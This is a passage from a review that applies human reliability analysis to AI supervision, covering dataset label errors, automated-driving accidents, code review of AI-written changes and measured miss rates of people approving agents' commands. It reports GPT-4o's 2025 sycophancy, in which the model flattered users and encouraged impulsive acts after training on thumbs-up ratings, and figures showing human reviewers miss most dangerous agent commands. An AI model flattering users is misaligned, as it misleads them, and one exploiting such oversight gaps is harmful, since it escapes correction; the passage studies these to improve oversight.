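Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person takes to judge one action, *N* is the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions a person has to watch for each dangerous one. In the simplest game, Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. The person's total time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

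Once the AI had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 actions. If it had attempted them this rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. The safer the AI is, the longer it takes to collect each dangerous example. The supervisor could not leave once the AI had reached this low rate, because it kept learning and sometimes forgot what it had learned about catastrophes. The trained Pong player still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games.

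The formula assumes that the person recognises every danger. If the person wrongly accepts a share *A* of them, collecting *N* correctly labelled examples takes

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N* ÷ (1 − *A*)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer spends 16.3 seconds on each command, as with the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Collecting 120 dangerous examples would take about 540 hours if the reviewer caught them all. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years, and the data would also contain about 760 dangerous commands labeled "safe". People also miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

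Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person only when the AI approaches an unfamiliar or dangerous situation, but whatever decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger. They also suggested using an AI that seeks out catastrophes early, which is reasonable in a game or simulation but not on a live database.

Claude Code's classifier does not need 120 labelled disasters before it can start, because it is a language model that follows written rules about what to block. Measuring how well it works still requires examples. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to notice. With so few, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Swapping the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers, can supply a test case in every session without waiting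 for an agent to misbehave.

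## Evidence from data audits, interviews and accident investigations

Experimenters who plant errors know where they are, but in ordinary work someone has to find the errors afterwards by relabelling old data, interviewing the people involved, reconstructing an accident or counting how often colleagues undo a change. Relabelling gives an error rate but seldom shows what caused the errors. Interviews and investigations can suggest causes, though they rarely measure how often errors occur.

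### Wrong labels in well-known datasets

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the results of two projects that relabelled all 50,000. For ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. The original label counts as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects. For ReaL, annotators accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed.

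The original labels have an error rate of 11.1% by ReImageNet's standard and 15.7% by ReaL's. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.4. The error rates and the 86% agreement imply that about 6% of labels are wrong by both standards and about 20% by at least one. An analyst could therefore defend any human error probability from 6% to 20% for the same set of labels.

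A further 30% of the images show several labelled objects. Guo counts the original label as correct if it names any of them, although a stricter auditor might require it to name the main one. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a label counts as correct if it matches the most common answer from about 50 people, and only 0.8% of labels don't. Ten classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000, which may partly explain the low rate, but a majority vote also hides any error that most people share.

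Error rates can be higher in datasets of text and code. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database queries. These rates are for different units, such as whole programs and single steps of reasoning, so comparing them is little help in judging which annotators were more careful.

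The auditor's answer key can also be wrong. When Zhu and Kang collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as deliberate errors, 16.4% turned out to be right. The official answers were incomplete, or the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

### Missing objects and the rule for counting them

In a dataset for object detection, annotators have to find every object as well as name it. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four widely used datasets. Annotators marked every possible object in three rounds, and others drew boxes around the marks. At least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The researchers counted errors under two rules. The loose rule includes any object with at least 50% confidence in its class, while the strict rule requires 80% confidence and a height of at least 40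 pixels.

| Dataset | Missing objects, loose rule | Missing objects, strict rule | Wrong class, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Under the loose rule, omissions far outnumber wrong names in all four datasets. KITTI's rate falls from 57.4% to 2.4% under the strict rule because most of its missing objects are small or hard to identify. Many lie in regions that the original project marked "don't care". An annotator who left those objects out was following the instructions, so an analyst should not count these omissions as human errors, although a developer may still want the objects labelled.

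The percentages in the table are also not human error probabilities, because Penquitt and colleagues divided the number of missing objects by the number of original labels. A human error probability would divide it by the number of objects present, since an annotator could have missed any of them. For KITTI, that gives 22,710 missing objects out of 63,348, or about 36%. Experts who searched a separate sample of 600 KITTI images estimated the rate at 41.5%. They also found that the new annotations still missed 11.6% of visible objects after the three rounds of searching.

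Auditors can also be biased by the labels that software suggests. In some datasets, Penquitt and colleagues' annotators were more likely to choose a class if the software had proposed it. The bias was clear for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent in KITTI. A statistical correction removed up to about half of it.

### Errors that a classifier repeats

Guo's figures also roughly indicate whether real labelling errors are random. Predictions from ResNet-50, a standard classifier, differ from the original labels on about a quarter of ImageNet images, and 28% of those labels are wrong. The classifier's prediction therefore differs from a wrong label on about 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, its prediction must match the annotators' error on about 4% of images, which is more than a third of the wrong labels.

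If annotators had picked wrong labels at random from 1,000 classes, the classifier would almost never have matched them, so something in the images must predict many of the errors. The classifier may have learned the annotators' confusions from ImageNet's training labels, or the annotators and the classifier may both mistake one object for a similar one. Either way, a model can reproduce these errors, so training experiments that reverse labels at random may understate the harm from real errors. Penquitt and colleagues similarly report that software that finds artificial label errors well has trouble finding real ones.

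An audit's results also depend on which items the auditor checks. In one of Guo's tests, all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images, and 61% of the images auditors could decide on were mislabelled. Checking only these images would find errors efficiently, but it would miss about four-fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier agrees with each of those. It would also overstate the overall error rate more than fivefold, so a random sample is better for estimating that rate.

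### What people in the car industry blame

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) investigates the causes of annotation errors through interviews with people who produce or use labels for automated driving. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the researchers conducted 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies, ranging from a carmaker to annotation suppliers, and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. They grouped the problems the experts described into 64 kinds, then dropped any with three mentions or fewer, which left 18 types of error.

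Saeeda and colleagues sort the types by whether they make data incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent. The columns below divide them again by where a remedy would have to start.

| | Annotator's own work | Organisation | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Missing attributes, such as whether an object is partly hidden | No feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; rare cases left out; biased choice of scenes | Sensors out of step |
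| **Accuracy** | Wrong class; badly drawn box; biased judgement | Wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance | |
| **Consistency** | Disagreement between annotators | Ambiguous instructions; purpose not explained; poor hand-offs; little review or logging; no common standards | Labels that do not line up across sensors |

Eleven of the 18 types are mainly organisational, five mainly concern the annotator's work and two concern equipment. Some could belong to a different group. For example, an annotator can choose the wrong level of detail by marking only the face when the project wanted the whole head, but a manager can also do so by supplying an unsuitable list of classes.

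In human reliability analysis, most of the organisational types would count as performance shaping factors rather than errors. For example, a missing feedback loop lets annotators repeat a wrong label. The individual errors often have organisational causes as well. The experts blamed wrong class labels on tired annotators, unclear boundaries between classes and poor checking.

Their examples show how an organisation can produce a systematic error. One project used a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams, so even careful annotators could not label a tram correctly. Another expert described annotators who approved automatic labels without really checking them, and said that a carmaker's requirements could be incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators.

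The study gives no error rates. "Ambiguous instructions" was the most common complaint about consistency, but the number of people who mention a problem does not measure how many labels it spoils. Only one of the 20 participants had the title "annotation expert". The others were mostly researchers, engineers and quality specialists, who may notice poor documents more readily than the tedium of a shift. The few mentions of fatigue as a separate problem are therefore weak evidence that fatigue is rare.

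Four industry experts later reviewed the list, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use. Another suggested adding the probability and severity of each error, which is roughly what human reliability analysis would supply.

Two of the same researchers helped to develop a remedy, described in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025). Under their proposal, developers and annotation firms first agree on what the labels are for, who owns the guidelines and how annotators will get feedback. The developers and firms then write separate rules for ordinary cases, difficult cases and cases to exclude, such as what to do with a pedestrian's reflection. Peng and colleagues matched the method to the 18 error types. This shows that the method addresses likely causes of error, but not how many errors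 it would prevent.

### Time limits, pay and chatbots

Journalists have documented conditions that the experts in Saeeda's study mention only briefly. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot had complicated instructions and sometimes only three minutes per answer. The same year, *Time* investigated Sama, a company whose workers in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama disputed this and said it expected 70 passages.

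The workers' figures allow about two to four minutes per passage, and Sama's nearly eight. *Time* reported that some passages were longer than 1,000 words, which would take about four minutes just to read. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA could therefore predict frequent failures on long passages. The journalists did not measure error rates, so their reports document the working conditions but do not show how those conditions affected the labels.

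A tight limit can also lead to violations. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid crowd workers to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of the text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use one and making copying harder reduced use by about half. This fits HSE's view that most violations come from people wanting to get the job done, because workers paid per summary earn more by finishing sooner.

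Using a chatbot is a violation only if the project forbids it, and the chatbot may be more accurate than the annotator. But if several annotators consult the same model, their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though their labels come from the same source.

The experts in Saeeda's study complained of changing rules and software that did not track versions. A label that was right under March's guidelines may look like an error to someone auditing with June's. Unless each label is stored with the version of the rules that applied, the auditor cannot tell annotators who ignored an instruction from those who never received it.

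### The death in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system failed.

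The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had prevented it from braking hard if a crash was already unavoidable, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down at a phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time.

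In human reliability analysis, failing to brake was an omission and using the phone was a violation. The evidence for both is unusually good. A camera in the car recorded the operator's gaze, and the streaming service's records showed a television programme playing throughout the trip. The operator told investigators that the phone had been in a purse and that the car's tablet was the distraction, but the tablet's data did not support this account. An analyst relying on the interview alone would have blamed the tablet's design.

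NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. Several earlier decisions had removed chances to recover from an operator's error:

- About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The remaining operator also took over the task of recording unusual events.
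- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the test system.
- Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. This count cannot provide an error rate, because supervisors usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and Uber kept no record of how many they checked.

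Some of the investigation's conclusions are inferences. The NTSB found that the second operator had provided a layer of safety, but it did not establish that a second person would have prevented this crash. Based on research into other operators, it called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The recordings show where the operator looked, but not whether months of reliable driving had caused the inattention or whether the operator would have watched television anyway.

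The case may also matter for training data. Uber ran the Tempe tests partly to collect data for improving the system, and operators marked events of interest for its engineers. An operator who is watching television will probably fail to mark some of these events, leaving gaps in the data. The NTSB did not investigate whether this happened.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

A more recent incident involved an error of commission. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

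The assistant's answer was wrong, but the cause is less clear. Another car had just driven past the bus, which might have suggested that passing was allowed. The video might also have been poor, or the assistant might have been in a hurry. An analyst would need to know what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant had to answer and how often assistants answer such questions correctly.

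The software also had problems. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a later federal inquiry into whether that recall's software update had worked. It would therefore be a mistake to blame remote assistants for every such incident. In this one, however, the car had stopped correctly and went ahead only after a person gave it the wrong information.

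### Users who liked a flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

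According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The users who pressed thumbs-up were not necessarily making errors, since someone who approves an answer they enjoyed has reported a preference accurately. The error arises when a developer treats that enjoyment as evidence that the answer was good for the user. Approval then works like a systematic wrongful acceptance, which is exploitable because a model can easily learn to agree with people.

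OpenAI's account shows that the update included the new reward based on the buttons, that the model became more sycophantic and that OpenAI released it. It does not prove that the reward caused the episode. OpenAI calls its causal explanation an "early assessment", in which several changes "may have played a part" in combination. To isolate the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without it and compare the two, and it reports no such test.

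The failure to catch the problem is better documented. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released the update because of these positive results and later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial probably had the same weakness as the training, because the new reward favoured answers that users liked and the trial measured whether users liked them. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a small group's would normally get.

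### Twice the output and no more reverts

If tired or hurried supervisors let many more errors through, a company that doubles its output with AI should see more faulty work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to do this in June 2025. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

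| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a feature there.

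This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps many of the old reviews caught little, or the AI reviewers caught much of what people now missed. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully and approved it without comment. After He and colleagues adjusted for size, author and month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, so reviewers had not simply stopped looking at them.

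But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. The share of changes that are reverted therefore depends on both how many are faulty and how many of the faults people find. If the share of faulty changes rose by half while the chance of noticing each fault fell by a third, the share reverted would stay the same. Less human review could plausibly reduce the chance that people notice a fault.

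Reverts also miss faults that developers repair with a new change, security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues warn that their measures cover only a short period and leave out incidents. The company may also have used AI for the safer changes. The number of reverts can also rise while their share of all changes stays stable. Reverts per developer grew about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests grew about 1.8-fold.

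Code reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with it.

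A count of reviews can overstate how much people check. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public code site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. People who took part often gave the agent further instructions instead of assessing the code themselves. Someone who tells an agent to add a feature leaves a comment in the review record, but may not have looked for errors.

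## Whether standard error rates hold for AI supervision

The standard methods usually predict human error rates to within a factor of ten in the industries they were developed for. Their published rates look far too low for people who approve an AI agent's commands. Their estimates of how much better or worse these people do under different conditions seem somewhat more accurate, though there is little data to test this.

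### How well the methods predict in their own industries

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes the main test of the older methods, which Barry Kirwan and colleagues published in 1997. Thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true error rates only Kirwan's team knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick screening method from the nuclear industry.

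No method clearly beat the others. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors, summarises the results. The estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the true rates. Precision, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, averaged 72% and ranged from 60% to 87%.

If the true error rate is 1%, any estimate from 0.1% to 10% counts as precise, and more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than this factor of ten. Estimates this rough may be good enough for choosing which of a plant's tasks to improve first, but not for deciding whether a labelling project needs one reviewer or three.

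The later International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with how crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway. The predictions varied a lot, but a single team applied each method, with one exception, so nobody could separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts.

A follow-up study in the United States assigned at least two teams to most methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compares nine teams' predictions with the results of four crews at a plant's training simulator. The last column below adds a 95% interval for the true failure rate.

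| Difficulty of the action | Crews that failed | Failure rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Difficult | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| Easy | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

The study had so few crews that it could test the ranking of the actions much better than the probabilities. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. Teams that used the same method usually differed in their estimates by a factor of ten or less, though SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods. One large discrepancy arose because a team had misunderstood what counted as a failure.

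Many teams of analysts underestimated the failure rate for the hardest action, which every crew got wrong. Liao and colleagues attribute the underestimates to analysts who had not worked out how the accident would unfold, or who drew wrong assumptions from interviews with plant staff. Estimates for the easiest action also varied widely, which suggests that analysts disagree about how reliable people are even in good conditions.

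These teams also had advantages that an analyst of AI supervision would lack. They visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. Some had already taken part in the international study.

### Counting errors in simulators

Newer methods rely more on counts and less on judgement. Three tables in Xing and colleagues' IDHEAS-DATA give base error rates for unfamiliar situations, incomplete or unreliable information, and complex tasks. Another 17 tables show how conditions such as noise or fatigue change those rates. One of the remaining tables lists situations in which a large share of people failed, and approving an AI agent's commands may belong in it.

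Some of the most detailed error counts come from South Korea. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) analyses 165 training sessions that licensed operators completed in simulated digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019.

| Task | Errors | Opportunities | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an alarm | 1 | 1,387 | 0.07% |
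| Checking an indicator, such as whether a valve is closed | 19 | 9,572 | 0.2% |
| Operating a simple control | 37 | 2,762 | 1.3% |
| Adjusting controls as the plant responds | 29 | 556 | 5.2% |
| Diagnosing a fault | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The tasks with the most data are those that least resemble supervising an AI. Diagnosis is probably the closest to working out what an unfamiliar command would do, but the operators had only 12 opportunities to make a diagnostic error. Park and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be as high as about 15%.

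Tasks in the same category can have very different error rates, even within the nuclear industry. Park and colleagues also had licensed operators use two simplified simulators. When adjusting controls as the plant responded, the operators made errors 35% of the time on one simulator (15 of 43) and 0.8% on the other (1 of 128), a difference of about 45-fold. A rate borrowed for an annotator could easily be wrong by as much.

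In the Korean data, operators and their colleagues in digital control rooms corrected only 65 of 251 errors, leaving 74% uncorrected. They did best when gathering information (44% uncorrected) and much worse when carrying out actions (87%). One established method assumes that a person's own review leaves only 10% of errors uncorrected, and that an extra crew member leaves 50%. Park and colleagues suggest that these assumptions may need adjusting. However, they counted every error as an opportunity for correction, and some may have been too minor for anyone to bother correcting.

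### How other industries changed the values

Analysts have adapted HEART and SPAR-H to several industries, which gives some idea of what a version for AI supervision would involve. Gibson and Kirwan's *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* describes CARA, a version of HEART for air traffic controllers. CARA keeps HEART's formula but has new task categories. Where possible, its developers set the base rates by averaging error rates from experiments, simulations and existing databases.

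| Controller's task in CARA | Base error rate |
|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with both sound and light | 0.0004 |
| Search a display that contains some confusable information | 0.005 |
| Identify a routine conflict between aircraft | 0.01 (provisional) |
| Respond to a visual change in the display | 0.13 |
| Resolve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 |
| Notice an unanticipated change in the radar display | 0.3 |

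Controllers are 750 times as likely to miss an unanticipated change as a trusted alarm. A dangerous command in an ordinary-looking prompt is more like the unanticipated change. An analyst who classed the prompt as an alarm, because it interrupts the user and requires a response, would greatly underestimate the chance that the user misses the command.

CARA's developers had less evidence for the effects of working conditions, so they took most of those multipliers from older methods. For example, the maximum multiplier for time pressure is 11 in both HEART and CARA. CARA lists "trust in system" as a condition but gives it no multiplier, although it would be highly relevant to AI.

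In one safety case for an aircraft landing system, CARA's results mostly fell within a factor of ten of HEART's. Gibson and Kirwan rightly say that this comparison does not show whether either method is accurate.

Britain's railways have their own version of HEART, called RARA, with eight task categories and 27 error-producing conditions in place of HEART's 38. Its multiplier for a shortage of time is 11, the same as HEART's. Ciani, Guidi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, criticise RARA for depending too much on the individual analyst, who has to put a number on the strength of each condition. They used a simpler procedure, in which the analyst chooses verbal ratings, and obtained results similar to RARA's. They had no observed error rates to compare with, so they could not test whether either method's results were accurate.

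Petro-HRA, the oil industry's adaptation of SPAR-H, replaces the separate base error rates for diagnosis (0.01) and action (0.001) with a single base rate of 0.01. Using it for AI supervision would avoid having to decide whether a demonstrator who guides a robot arm is mainly thinking or mainly acting. It would also raise the base rate tenfold for any task that SPAR-H treats as pure action.

A version for AI supervision could keep one of these formulas, but it would need its own task categories and, above all, its own base rates.

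### Predicted and observed miss rates

The experiments on people who approve an agent's actions allow a direct comparison with the standard values. HEART's figures in the table below come from the earlier worked example of a supervisor who approves routine commands. THERP's come from the table on checking someone else's work in the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook.

| | Share of errors or bad actions missed |
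|---|---|
| **Predicted** | |
| THERP, routine check with written materials | 0.10 |
| HEART, harmful conditions at half strength | 0.11 |
| THERP, routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| HEART, harmful conditions at full strength | 0.26 |
| THERP, one member of a two-person team checking the other | 0.50 |
| **Observed** | |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 0.24 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 0.40 |
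| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 0.86 |

Anthropic's figure has a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.88, so chance cannot explain the gap. HEART's estimates are too low by a factor of three to eight. Part of the gap may come from the experiment, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. But people in the other two experiments also missed more than HEART's highest estimate, except those with the best interface.

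Both of HEART's estimates would count as precise by the standard of Kirwan's study, because they are within a factor of ten of the 0.86 error rate of Anthropic's testers. That standard is easy to meet when people usually fail, since any estimate above 0.086 would pass. A developer cares more about how many dangerous commands people catch. HEART's estimates imply that supervisors catch 74% to 89% of them, but the testers caught 14%.

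Allowing for dependence raises the predicted miss rate, but not to 86%. If the analyst treats the agent's bad proposal as the first failure and the supervisor's approval as the second, then under THERP's "high" dependence a checker who would ordinarily miss 10% of errors misses 55%. Reaching 86% would take a degree of dependence of about 85%, which means the supervisor would go along with the agent on 85% of occasions and check normally on the rest.

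Other choices would have come closer to the result. HEART's category for an unfamiliar task performed at speed has a base error rate of 0.55. CARA's error rate for noticing an unanticipated change is 0.3, and multiplying it by 3, the maximum for low vigilance, gives 0.9. But it is easy to find a suitable category after seeing the result, and before the experiment an analyst could have defended any rate from 0.02 to 1.

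The underestimate resembles the one in the US simulator study, where many teams of analysts were too optimistic about the action that every crew failed. In both cases, analysts could describe the task as routine, with a low base error rate, but that description left out what made it hard.

### Whether relative effects hold up better

An analyst with the wrong base rate might still correctly predict how much a condition such as repetition changes the error rate. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. The miss rate rose by a factor of about 1.14, close to HEART's maximum of 1.1 for the first half hour of repetitive work.

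This apparent success is misleading, because the catch rate fell by more than two thirds, from 17% to 5%. A miss rate that starts at 83% can rise by a factor of only about 1.2, even if nothing is caught, so HEART's multipliers make sense only when errors are fairly rare.

The odds of a miss give a fairer comparison. They rose from about 4.9 (83 to 17) early in the session to 19 (95 to 5) later, a factor of about 3.9. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness, which covers the effects of prolonged monitoring. Applying it to the odds, as in SPAR-H's correction for several harmful conditions, would raise a miss rate of 83% to 96%, close to the observed 95%.

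The experiment by Hossain and colleagues allows a second check. The miss rate was 55% with the short description and 24% with the consequence statement, so the odds of a miss were 3.8 times as high with the short description. This ratio is closer to SPAR-H's 1995 multipliers for poor equipment than to the later value of 10, though a short description may not count as poor equipment.

Both effects are within a factor of three of SPAR-H's values. Two comparisons are a weak test, particularly because the early and late results in Anthropic's study come from different people. But they do suggest measuring the base rate on the actual job, then using the published multipliers to guess which change in conditions would help most.

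### What carries over without the numbers

Much of a human reliability analysis does not depend on its error rates. By splitting the approval task into steps, an analyst could recommend showing people the consequences of an action without having an accurate error probability for any step. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with more information did approve fewer unsafe requests.

The warning about dependence also applies to AI supervision. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that its classifier missed, and Korean crews left most of their own errors uncorrected. In both cases, an analyst who assumed that the second check was independent would have overestimated how many errors it would catch.

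Some harmful conditions also occur in other industries. Park and colleagues compared automatic and manual control during the start-up of a simulated reactor. Students made more errors on tasks that involved the automatic control, apparently because they stopped watching the core temperature while the automation raised the power. Licensed operators showed no significant difference. The result for students was significant only at the 10% level, but it fits the evidence that people monitor automation poorly when they have other tasks. The results also suggest that training on the particular system may help.

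### Where the comparison breaks down

Kirwan could score the practitioners because every task had a known error rate, and the American researchers could because they had defined failure in advance. But an annotator's task may have no agreed answer. Chew and colleagues found very different error rates for the same labels depending on which of two standards they used. However much HRA's tables improved, an analyst could not use them to decide which of these rates to predict.

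Simulator data also come from people who have reason to expect trouble. All 20 training scenarios in the Korean digital control rooms involved a fault or an emergency. Because of the prevalence effect, simulator error rates may be too low for a supervisor who sees hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one, even if every other condition is the same.

Approving a dangerous command is also an error of commission, a type of error the field long neglected. In *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082*, Boring (2018) notes that the original 1997 edition of this widely used guide to HRA in nuclear plants did not discuss errors of commission or dependence. The revised guide covers both. By the time of the revision, analysts could choose from more than 60 HRA methods.

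AI systems also change faster than the equipment in a plant. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that any analysis of a system that keeps learning will quickly go out of date. People could also lose practice as the system improves, as in Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation, until they supervise in name only. A single error probability can't describe such a gradual change. Skogstad and colleagues also warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who almost never act but must take over in an emergency.

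Skogstad and colleagues also consider how to fit AI into existing methods. An analyst could treat it as part of the interface, as a source of complexity or as something that requires training. If people come to treat the AI as a colleague, the analyst could rate it under teamwork, one of Petro-HRA's factors. But the values for all these factors date from before such systems existed, so they would prefer new task types and factors.

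Skogstad and colleagues are among the few HRA specialists to mention people who train AI. They describe a system that makes the decisions while people give it feedback to improve it over time. Because this is a form of trial and error, they expect hazardous industries to avoid it, so HRA would not normally apply. They add in passing that analysing the reliability of the trainer "could in itself be interesting", but do not attempt it. However, annotators now give this kind of feedback to AI systems that act well beyond their training setting.

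Training a policy can also raise the error rate of the people who judge its outputs, even if every condition on an HRA worksheet stays the same. This happened to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, although critics doubt that an ordinary training run would have the same effect.

### Later work on people and automation

Some recent studies apply HRA to crews who work with automated systems, though usually after an accident. Jafarli and Al-Douri analyse the March 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. A faulty sensor caused software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The crew cut electrical power to the trim system, which stopped the software, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored power, and the software pushed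 the nose down again.

Jafarli and Al-Douri identify 13 failures by the crew: nine in taking action, three in making decisions and one in gathering information. They connect these to causes such as a noisy cockpit, poor communication and training that had not mentioned the software. They also calculate probabilities, for example that high stress and poor attention raise the chance of operating the control column wrongly from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

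These probabilities come from *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025), which used nuclear simulator data, expert knowledge and psychological research to model how working conditions lead to errors. Levine tested the models against the records of German nuclear plants and the US simulator study, neither of which involved pilots. The crash analysis is therefore more convincing as an account of what went wrong than as an estimate of how likely it was.

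Skogstad and colleagues note that analysing a past event is much easier than predicting a future one, because the analyst already knows how the people and the system behaved. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave to future work how an AI itself can fail and how likely each failure is. An analysis of agent supervision would need both, since a reviewer's error rate depends on which errors the agent makes.

### Measuring the rate on the actual job

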